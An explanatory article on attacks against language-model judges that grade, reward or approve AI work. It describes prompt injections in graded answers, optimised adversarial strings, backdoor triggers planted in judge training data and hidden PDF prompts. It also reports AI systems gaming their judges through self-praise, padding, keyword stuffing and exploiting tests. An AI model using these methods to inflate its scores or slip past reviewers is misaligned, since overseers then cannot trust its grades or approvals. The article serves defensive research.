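# Attacks on the judging role of language models that also act

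## What are the judging and acting roles, and who attacks the judge?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, compares, accepts or rejects work. The actor is the model that produces the work or takes the actions under review. Often one model does both jobs. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and costly, and because many tasks, such as writing a research report, have no answer key for a program to check against. Judges grade benchmark answers, supply the rewards that train other models, and decide whether a software agent may run a command. A text that leads the judge to accept bad work can therefore produce a wrong grade, train a model to produce more bad work, or let a harmful command through.

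A developer might give a coding agent a bug report, have it write a patch (a set of changes to the code), and then ask the same agent whether to approve the patch. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, recreated this situation with real issues from open-source projects. They planted comments in the project's files, written as if by a maintainer, that pushed the agent towards insecure code. They kept only the cases where the agent went along, so every patch under review had a security hole and should have been refused. They asked for the verdict in the same turn as the patch, in the next turn, or in a fresh context (a new conversation that presented the patch as outside material). In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when the conversation made it look like the model's own work. When the model approved such a patch, the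 planted comments had already corrupted the actor, and the judge, which ran on the same weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training), failed to stop the result.

### The judge prompt and the forms of judging

A judge's only input is one text, the judge prompt. It usually contains instructions with a scoring scale, the task, the candidate (the answer, patch or action record being judged) and a fixed format for the verdict, so that ordinary software can extract the score. Some judge prompts also include a correct answer for reference. Under the prompt in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the judge must award up to five points, the first for relevance and the last for expert quality, and write a justification of at most 100 words before the score. Under a prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking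 During RL* (2026), the judge must rate from 0 to 10 how strongly a response manipulates its own evaluation, and must not assume that the candidate's comments accurately describe what the candidate does. The prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) presents two answers side by side and includes a warning against favouring one for its position, its length or the name of the assistant.

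Such warnings show fairly well where judges have gone wrong before, but they are only more text. Labels and markers separate the candidate from the instructions, but the model reads both as a single sequence, and words in the candidate can change the verdict for reasons unrelated to its quality.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a judge as R = P(X, C), where X is the set of candidates, C the evaluation context and R the result. With one candidate the result is a score or a label, with two it is a choice between them, and with more it is a ranking. The judge's task also depends on the context. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict what a software environment will return after an agent acts, describes two judging schemes with different contexts. In one, the judge sees the true output and picks whichever of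 two predictions is closer to it. In the other, the judge is reference-free, meaning it has no true output, and it decides whether a prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a reference-free judge of reasoning problems also judges plausibility, whatever its instructions ask for, unless it first commits to its own answer.

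A judge can also approve or block an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the commands it has flagged. Whether a command is acceptable depends largely on what the user authorised, so there is seldom a reference answer to give the judge.

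### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge's true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. The judge's discrimination is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts everything.

Zhou measured all three with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that answered grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers. Zhou determined which answers were right by checking for an exact match with solutions that neither role saw. The model had to answer without written reasoning, which Zhou required to keep its accuracy low, so the figures show how the rates combine but are little guide to how a leading model of 2026 would do. The figures below are scaled to 100 answers and rounded.

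| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Wrong answers | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| All answers | 71 | 29 | 100 |

Before rounding, the true-positive rate is 0.96, the false-positive rate 0.65 and the discrimination 0.31. Someone who saw only the verdicts would put the model's accuracy at about 71%, when it was 21%. The general relation is

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

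When the actor is weak, most candidates are wrong, so the second term dominates. If the actor had been right 90 times in 100, the same judge would have accepted about 87 correct answers and 6 or 7 wrong ones, and its pass rate would have been close to the actor's true accuracy.

A judge that returns a score has false-positive and false-negative rates only once a threshold is chosen. To avoid choosing one, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Security engineers tend to count a dangerous action that the judge lets through as a false negative, but it is a false positive if "positive" means that the judge accepts the work. For example, Anthropic reports a false-negative rate of 17% on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, which would be a false-positive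 rate of 17% under the second definition.

A judge's error rate depends on the candidates it judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt tuned on 15 directories reached 80% exact agreement with human labels on those directories, but the same prompt reached 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. An attacker exploits this dependence by deliberately changing the candidates.

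### Where one model holds both roles

Training is the oldest of these places. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, does this without a separate reward model. When a judge supplies the rewards or picks the preferred answers, its verdicts are the only information about quality that either procedure uses.

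In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a chat model judge its own answers. After answering a harmful request, the model was told, in the same conversation, to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it. The rewrites became training data. In a second stage, the resulting model wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model, usually one that had only been pretrained on text, picked the less harmful of each pair under one of 16 principles. A preference model trained on about 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness then supplied the reward.

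In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues removed the separate reward model. Their Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt, scored each answer out of 5 three times, and averaged the scores. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair for DPO training, and pairs with equal scores were discarded. The next version of the model then repeated the process, both writing and judging the answers. Over three versions, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a public leaderboard rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. However, another language model, GPT-4, decided those wins, and the method brought no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, where correctness is easiest to check independently. The results were good evidence that training a model on its own verdicts could lead judges to rate its answers more highly, but weaker evidence that the answers had become more correct.

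Production models have since adopted this arrangement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes a model that acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the actor network is also the reward model for such tasks, and training improves both skills together. DeepSeek reasons that what the model has learned about solving problems also helps it grade them. Both companies still use programmatic checks for work that a program can verify, so they use self-judging, in which the same weights produce and judge a candidate, mostly where independent checks are hardest to get. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, combines the two signals. A copy of the policy compares reasoning paths in pairs, each path earns the average of its comparisons, and the method adds a weighted share of that average to a reward for the final answer.

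A judge can also choose among several answers after a model is deployed, a role that the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls verification. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trained a single image-and-text model as both critic and policy, then used its self-critique to choose among its own answers. This selection doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still pick a wrong answer that the judge rates highly, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one.

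Of all these uses, users of coding agents are most likely to encounter self-review and the approval of actions. Khullar and colleagues note that command-line coding agents already review their own pull requests, the formal proposals to merge a patch. OpenAI introduced a reviewing agent for its coding tool Codex in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a separate agent in a separate model call, because an agent trained to finish the task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), automated approval became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October the company announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The argument for automated approval is that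 people do the job poorly. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% stopped a planted dangerous command, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and people with more at stake may check more carefully.

### How much the judge and the actor share

The judge and actor are closest when they share a conversation, as in the critique stage of Constitutional AI. The judge then reads the candidate as its own earlier turn, with everything that led up to it. In a fresh context, the judge has the same weights as the actor but doesn't see that history, as in self-rewarding training and the new-conversation version of the patch review. During training, the judge may be a frozen copy of the policy or may change along with it.

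The next case is two models with the same base but different fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The second stage of Constitutional AI is close to this, since a pretrained model judged answers from a model that had been trained further. Models of one family differ in size or version but share a developer and usually have similar training data. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to reward the stronger 2.5 Flash. Claude Code's check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described its design. It was therefore from the same family as the agent it reviewed, and would have had the same weights whenever the agent also ran on Sonnet 4.6.

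The least related pairings use models from different families, such as a Llama judge for a Qwen policy. Even so, University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that judges from different families still share much of their pretraining text. The effect of relatedness is also easy to confuse with that of ability, since a judge from another family may simply be a better or worse one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 pairings of judge and policy and found that training fooled the more accurate judges less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69), but 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of a judge's own skill from that of its advantage in skill over the policy.

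### Three sources of adversarial input

The most familiar attacker is an outsider with a stake in the verdict who writes or alters the text that the judge will read. Such attackers often use prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions placed in material it should treat as data. Al Masoud and colleagues review a 2024 attack of this kind that makes a judge select the attacker's chosen response. An outsider can also attack the judge through the actor, as in the patch experiment, where the planted comments were aimed at the model writing the code.

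A policy can reach the same result without an attacker, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that a policy can learn to insert praise of itself into its predictions, which raises the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found a milder case, in which over-trained models added stock reassurances to most of their answers to hostile prompts. The same thing can happen across a whole research field. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire describe developers of search systems who build a judge's signal into their products, after which the judge's leaderboard rewards resemblance to the judge. They compare this to defining "relevant" as the top 20 results of one keyword-ranking method, which would give that method a perfect score.

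The third source of attacks is an actor that works out how its judge behaves and writes to suit it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automated optimiser that was meant to improve another model's prompt. It identified the keywords a judge favoured and made every rationale open with a preamble full of them. The paper also describes runs that exploited the test and reported 47 correct out of 47, with a written plan to output one exact string; the same system scored 68.1% in a cleaned environment without tools. Neither case required a hidden long-term aim. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer. They warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that conceals its intent, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

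The text the judge sees may look alike in all three cases, but the attackers have different resources. An outsider may get one attempt and no feedback. A policy in training gets thousands of scored attempts, without understanding the judge. A deliberate actor may need few attempts, and it can behave well when it expects a careful check.

### Attack, error and bias

A judge can wrongly accept an answer without being attacked. Some errors are random. The judge may give the same candidate different scores on different readings, which is why Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores. Other errors are consistent biases, which averaging does not remove. Judges tend to favour longer answers, and in pairwise choices the order of the answers can decide the outcome. When Yuan and colleagues compared their finished models, they ran every pair in both orders and counted a disagreement as a tie.

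A judge's bias becomes a means of attack when a person or a training process selects answers that exploit it. A judge biased toward longer answers may misrank a few of them in a one-off comparison, but if its scores are used as reward, the policy learns to pad its answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a successor to self-rewarding training had to add an explicit correction for this.

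Judge hacking occurs when optimisation raises a judge's acceptance rate without a matching rise in true quality. Detecting it requires a hidden check and a measurement from before the optimisation began. The judge in the table accepted its 51 wrong answers before any training against it, so those count as ordinary error. Only an increase beyond 51, while accuracy stayed the same, would count as hacking.

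## How can instructions hidden in the judged material change a verdict?

An outsider who submits work for judging writes part of the judge's input. Suppose a language model marks an online exam. The grading software pastes each student's answer into a template that contains the question, a reference answer and a rubric (the written rules for awarding marks). The model reads the result as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The labels that mark where the answer begins and ends are part of that sequence, and a student can imitate them.

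Developers train chat models to follow instructions in their input, so a sentence in the answer being judged that reads like an instruction can have the same effect as one in the judge's prompt template. The attacker needs no access to the model and doesn't have to improve the rest of the answer.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested automatic grading systems and found that after a successful injection, the grader's written reasoning often mentioned following an updated instruction. They also measured attention, the weight a model places on each part of its input as it writes, in the small open model Qwen3-4B. Sentences in the rubric normally received between 0.005 and 0.015. The injection lowered attention to the rubric by about 0.001, compared with about 0.0002 elsewhere, and the injected text itself received more attention than the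 rubric. The injection therefore seems to compete with the rubric for influence, although attention is an imperfect guide to cause. When the researchers added protective instructions to the prompt, the one that best suppressed the injection did not receive the most attention.

### The parts of a grading prompt that an attacker can target

In the same study, the attacker is a student who doesn't know the questions, the rubric, or which model does the grading. The student prepares one passage in advance and attaches it to every answer. Li, Filippov and colleagues wrote five such passages by hand, each aimed at a different part of the grader's task.

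| Target | What the injected passage does |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Claims that the marking rules have changed and now reward any answer |
| Reference answer | Claims that any response, even a blank one, now counts as correct |
| Question | Replaces the question with a trivial one and answers it |
| Verdict | Asks directly for full marks |
| Grader's role | Casts the grader as a teacher who is always lenient |

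The passages aimed at the rubric, the reference answer and the question give the grader false information about the task rather than telling it to stop grading, so a model that would refuse a bare request for full marks might still apply a false rubric presented as the current one. The study reports one success rate for all five passages together, so it doesn't show which target is the most vulnerable.

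It also tried two less direct methods. In one, a second language model wrote a passage and revised it over several rounds based on how it changed the scores of a batch of practice answers. In the other, the attached passage contained no instruction, only 32 invented examples of graded work in which answers of any quality, including blank ones, received full marks and an approving explanation. Real grading systems often include marked answers to show the model how strict to be, and a model can learn a false standard from false examples in the same way.

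The tests covered 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. The graders were GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of them the largest model its developer offered. An attack counted as a success if it raised the score at all, and the average success rate was 56.9%. The handwritten passages raised the scores Llama 3.1 8B gave every time, by an average of 40% to 83% of the available marks depending on the set of questions. They raised the scores Gemini 3 Flash gave in 84% to 91% of cases. Because any rise counted, some successes may reflect ordinary variation between gradings of the same answer, but such variation could not produce gains as large as those from Llama.

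Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model. The handwritten and machine-revised passages each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. The invented examples were more effective, and they still raised its scores in 40% of cases after the researchers added a warning about manipulation to the grading prompt. Resistance to commands in a student's answer therefore does not necessarily extend to invented examples.

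The machine-revised passages did worse than the handwritten ones, even though the attacking model could keep improving its work. Li, Filippov and colleagues attribute this to the grader's feedback, which was only a number and didn't show why a passage had failed. The attacking model had also developed its passages only against Gemini 3 Flash, so its results on the other four graders partly measure how well an attack on one model carries over to another.

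### Searching for the words that move a verdict

Two papers from early 2024 treated the attack as an optimisation problem, in which a program searches for the words that change the verdict most. The models they attacked are now old, but later work still builds on their methods.

JudgeDeceiver, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced, attacks a judge that picks the best of several answers. The attacker has a bad answer to one known question and wants to attach a short string of tokens, δ, that makes the judge choose it. The method needs a copy of a model whose internal probabilities the attacker can read. It looks for the δ that minimises

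loss(δ) = α × [−log P(target verdict)] + β × [−log P(target option)] + λ × perplexity(δ).

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write a whole sentence declaring the attacker's answer the best. The second does the same for the single token that names the option, such as the letter B, because that token decides the result. The third penalizes perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model, to steer the search away from obvious gibberish that a filter could catch. The weights α, β and λ balance the three terms.

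The attacker doesn't know which answers will compete with the bad one. Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 write substitutes and added up the loss across every position the attacker's answer could occupy. At each step, the program used the model's gradients (estimates of how a small change in the input would change the loss) to shortlist replacement tokens, tried a batch of them, and kept the best.

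On 20 questions, the optimised strings won 88% to 93% of contests judged by OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B, while a handwritten sentence praising the answer won roughly 10% to 20%. The optimised strings won in both answer orders in 79% to 87% of cases. In further tests on one question, leaving out the first or second term of the loss lowered success from 97% to 87% or 84%, respectively. Leaving out the third term, which makes the string look natural, raised success only to 98%. The number of competing answers had a larger effect. A string optimised on sets of four answers won at least 98% of contests among two, three or four answers, but 79% of contests among five.

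In the final version of the paper, Shi and colleagues extended the attack to search engines, software agents' choice of tools, and the AI feedback used in training. They also found that the existing detection methods they tried were insufficient.

JudgeDeceiver has to repeat its search for every question, but Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a single phrase that would raise the score of any text. Their program tried each word in an English vocabulary, kept the one that most raised the average score of a set of sample texts, and then chose the next word in the same way. The samples were only 40 summaries or 24 dialogue replies, and the judge was FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters. On texts not used in the search, adding a four-word phrase raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63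 for dialogue replies.

These phrases worked because the judge had learned to associate certain words with high scores. They weren't instructions in the ordinary sense, so they could still change the verdict of a judge that reliably ignored commands inside a candidate.

Optimised text has done less well in later tests. Promptfoo, a company that tests language-model applications for security flaws, reports success rates of over 30% for one type of optimised suffix and 15% to 17% for another, in an entry that names small judges such as Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, included an attack modelled on Raina's phrases in a larger benchmark. After adjusting for changes in text quality, they found that neither this attack nor those that used a model's gradients raised scores on average for any of the four judges in their main comparison.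 They gave every search a fixed number of steps, so a longer search might do better.

### Scores against comparisons

Raina and colleagues also attacked FlanT5-xl when it compared two texts, with little success. Adding a four-word phrase to a text raised its average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. They argue that a scoring judge sees only the altered text, so the phrase just has to push the model into an unfamiliar region where it happens to predict high scores. In a comparison, they argue, the phrase must help against whatever text it is compared with.

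However, JudgeDeceiver reached success rates of about 90% against judges that compared answers, so comparison doesn't protect a judge from every optimised attack. Shi and colleagues optimised a string for one known question, using the internal probabilities of the model that would judge it, while Raina and colleagues wanted a phrase that would work on any text. The owner of a web page who wants to win a particular search is closer to Shi's situation, and an exam candidate who hasn't seen the questions is closer to Raina's.

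RobustJudge, a benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, covers both scoring and comparison, with 15 attacks, 13 judge models and a set of defences. Eight of the attacks follow fixed recipes, such as injecting a command, pretending that the grading is already finished, or supplying a false chain of reasoning. The other seven search for effective text. For each task, a weak model wrote a poor answer, and people checked that it was poor. A scoring judge then rated that answer with and without the attack, while a comparing judge chose between the attacked answer and the reference.

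The most effective attack combined several handwritten tricks in one passage. In tests on machine translation, it ranked first against all four judges in the main comparison, with a success rate of 94.55% for scores and 51.06% for comparisons. The benchmark defines success differently for each, so the gap between these figures is not strong evidence in favour of comparison.

For scores, the benchmark calculates

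adjusted gain = 0.1 × (change in the judge's score) − (change in measured quality),

where a separate program measures quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Any gain above zero is a success. The subtraction is there so that an attack gets no credit for making an answer better, but it can also give credit where the judge did nothing wrong. Suppose the judge gives an answer 3 out of 10 both before and after the attack, and the added text lowers the measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45. The adjusted gain is 0.05, and the attack counts as a success even though the score never moved. For comparisons, the benchmark counts every time the judge fails to choose the reference answer, in either order, including times when it would have made the same mistake without an attack. Both rates can therefore overstate what the injected text achieved, for different reasons, and neither should be read as the share of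 judges' decisions that an attacker can reverse.

For newer models, the average gain in score is more informative than the success rate. In a test of ten judges against seven attacks, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.82% of the time, but the average adjusted gain was only 0.118, a little over one point out of ten. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, the success rate was 92.10% and the average gain was 0.256. One attack, which told the model to disregard what came before, gained 0.86 on that model. A jump from the lowest score to the highest counts as 0.9 before the adjustment for quality, so a handwritten command could produce close to the largest possible error. Neither the ability to reason at length nor specialised training as a judge gave consistent protection.

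Failure rates also depended on the type of task. Across three attacks, four judges that compare answers failed to choose the reference in an average of 74.0% of cases for code summaries and 69.6% for summaries of ordinary text. The averages for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge were between 28.3% and 30.9%. A judge can check a mathematical answer against firm requirements, but a summary can be better or worse in many ways, so a false claim about its quality is harder to refute. The judges also differed widely. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 6.8% of cases and Mistral-7B in 60.0%.

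Li, Xu and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge platform, without knowing which model or filters it used. Standard injections changed its scores only slightly. They then had another language model repeatedly revise a flawed answer, guided by the scores the service returned, but this did not produce a stable rise either. When they added long stretches of irrelevant text to the revised answer, the scores began to swing as the length changed. At some lengths, the basic service gave the answer about 8 out of 10 even though it still contained all its errors. A more advanced version also gave about 8 at some lengths, but only about 1 at others. The researchers tested only one answer, so their results show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

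### Attacks that carry over from one judge to another

Attackers often don't know which model will judge their work, so they need text that works on models they have never tested. Raina and colleagues tried phrases found with FlanT5-xl on Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The phrases worked on nearly all of these models when they scored dialogue replies. Results for summaries were mixed, and GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases than to longer ones, perhaps because the extra words exploited quirks that only FlanT5-xl had.

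Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks that had succeeded on one judge also worked on others. They tested five judges: two Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. Success rates against GPT-4, a model from 2023, ranged from 28.6% to 45.7% across four attacks, while those against the smaller Gemma model ranged from 55.5% to 73.8%. They conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable, but in their table Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the five, had an average rate of about 53%, compared with about 62% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

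Together, these results suggest that plain-language injections transfer between models better than strings found by gradient search. Any model that follows instructions can interpret a false claim about the rubric, while the effect of a gradient-search string usually depends on the exact weights of the model used to find it.

An attacker can also exploit the differences between judges. Maloyan and Namiot describe a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle in which entrants had to write short essays that made a group of judges disagree. The winning entry opened with a long run of rare words, followed by a command about the score. Fooling several judges at once is harder than fooling one, but an attacker who shifts one or two of their scores far enough can still change the average.

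### A trigger planted in the judge

An attacker who can influence a judge's training can teach it to give a high score whenever a chosen signal appears, so the candidate doesn't need to contain an instruction. Security researchers call this learned response a backdoor and the signal its trigger. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a backdoor with models from 2023 and 2024. They trained Mistral-7B to score answers from 1 to 5, using a public collection of graded examples, 10% of which they had altered. The trigger was a rare word, a type of sentence structure or a style of writing. They separately trained a Llama 3 model to include the trigger in everything it wrote, then had the judge score its answers to 80 standard prompts.

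The backdoor's effectiveness depended on what the attacker could change. Someone who posts text on the web, hoping a developer will collect it, controls the text but not the grade it receives. Tong and colleagues simulated this by adding the trigger only to examples that already had the top score, and the attacker's scores rose by 20%. The trigger always appeared alongside good work, so the quality of the work can account for the high score without it.

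A dishonest annotator can change the scores as well. An attacker who controls the entire training set, or who publishes a finished judge for others to download, can also choose which examples to alter. In this last case, the researchers put the trigger into low-scoring examples and changed their scores to 5. Because only the trigger could now explain the high scores, the judge learned to rely on it. The average score of the attacker's model rose from 1.5 to 4.9.

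Altering 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's score in one test and made the judge rank the attacker's model first 76.4% of the time in another. The method also worked on related kinds of judge when 10% of the training data was altered. Models that screen prompts for toxic content passed more than 80% of the toxic ones, and a model that ranks documents for a search system put the attacker's document first about 97% of the time. An attacker can also use the backdoor to harm rivals. If the judge has learned to associate the trigger with the lowest score, the attacker can publish a model component that inserts the trigger, and anyone who builds on that component will receive low scores.

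A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss a backdoor trigger worded as an ordinary phrase. The judge's owner would also see normal verdicts on nearly all work without the trigger. But the attacker needs access to the judge's training data or weights, which a student submitting an exam answer doesn't have.

### Hidden text in academic papers

A person who reads a submission may notice an instruction addressed to an AI grader, so attackers have a reason to hide it. They can do this easily in a PDF by writing the instruction in white letters on a white page. Software that extracts the PDF's text collects these letters along with everything else, so the model reads a passage that a human reviewer cannot see.

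Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested this with sums so simple that any mistake would have to come from the injection. They made PDF files with questions such as whether 1 + 2 equals 3. Some files had a line at the top, in white or black text, telling the model which answer to give, and others had no such line. They gave the files to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and found that even advanced models could follow the hidden line. GPT-4o answered the true-or-false question correctly without an injection, but called the correct sum false when either a white or a black line told it to. When the researchers instead showed the models screenshots of two of the files, none of the models could detect the white text. The danger is therefore that the text extracted from a file can include instructions that aren't visible on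 the page.

Researchers have tried the same trick in scientific papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, and most of the papers were in computer science. The International Conference on Machine Learning responded that submitting a paper with a hidden prompt meant to win a favourable review from a language model is scientific misconduct.

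Such a rule deters authors who fear being caught, but it doesn't make the reviewing model harder to fool. Promptfoo's database entry for the study *When Reject Turns into Accept* lists the affected systems as three automated reviewers (OpenReviewer, DeepReview and REVIEWER2) and the AI assessment tools of conferences such as AAAI. Another entry covers tools that read the submitted PDF to help a human reviewer. A reviewer who uses such a tool may pass on an injected opinion without seeing the hidden instruction that produced it.

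## Why do judges accept empty or merely restyled answers?

Some judges accept candidates that contain neither an injected instruction nor an answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their policy had stopped solving problems and wrote little except a short phrase announcing that a solution would follow. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked about 90% of these outputs as correct, even though its prompt always included the right answer.

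### Blank answers checked against a correct one

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such candidates on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that usually open a worked solution, including the word for "solution" in four languages. The general-purpose judges received the question, the reference answer and the candidate, and were told to compare only the final answers and to reject anything unclear or incomplete. None of the candidates contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive.

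The roughly 18,000 questions came from five benchmarks. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic, MATH has high-school problems and AIME has olympiad-level ones, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning span a wider range of subjects. The averages below cover all ten candidates and all five benchmarks. The highest rate is for the most successful pairing of candidate and benchmark.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Where the highest occurred |
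|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | GSM8K and AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | MATH |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | NaturalReasoning |

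Developers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers against a reference. Most of the general-purpose models date from 2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

An attacker needs only one candidate that works, so the highest acceptance rate matters more than the average. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten candidates but accepted one opener on 87% of AIME problems. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted fewer than 1% of the empty candidates on Multi-subject RLVR, yet it accepted a blank space on more than half of the MATH problems.

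Blocking these ten candidates would not remove the weakness. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the openers, and GPT-4o accepted one of the resulting phrases on half of the GSM8K problems. However, a judge they trained on deliberately truncated answers accepted almost none of the original ten.

Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with people's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Only this family showed the pattern, and the two Llama models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, were almost equally easy to fool.

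### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and approve the candidate's answer without checking it if their own matches the reference. They sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this, but rarely saw it in other models. They suggest that among the smaller Qwen models, the 0.5-billion-parameter model may reject any text that looks different from the reference, while the next sizes up may detect loose similarities but be unable to check them.

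To test the idea, they removed the question from the judge prompt, leaving only the candidate and the reference answer. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. A judge can't solve a problem that isn't in its prompt, so these drops fit the explanation. The drops also fit a simpler one, that the judge approves a question paired with its correct answer without solving anything. On NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so many of the errors there must have some other cause.

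Another experiment in the paper also supports this idea. Four judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts. On GSM8K, where the problems are easy, the judges accepted between 77.9% and 96.7% of the empty candidates. On AIME, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B accepted only 4.2% and about 8%, while the larger Qwen and Llama models accepted 38.1% and about 57%. Self-solving would produce roughly this pattern, because a judge would approve when its own answer matched the reference and reject when it got the problem wrong.

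Self-solving, where the judge works out the answer itself, is probably one of several causes, and its importance seems to vary with the judge and the task. When Llama 3 8B gave its verdict without written reasoning, it accepted 82.0% of the empty candidates on AIME, yet a model of that size could have solved few of those problems. General-Verifier's prompt also instructs it not to solve the question, though it may do so anyway. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence a partial validation and leave the mechanism to later work. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues goes beyond the evidence in describing self-solving as the root cause.

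Written reasoning was also an unreliable defence. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboards

Judges have also given high marks to empty answers when they had no reference answer. In October 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question, on three public benchmarks. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Arena-Hard-Auto compares answers to 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4. MT-Bench scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10.

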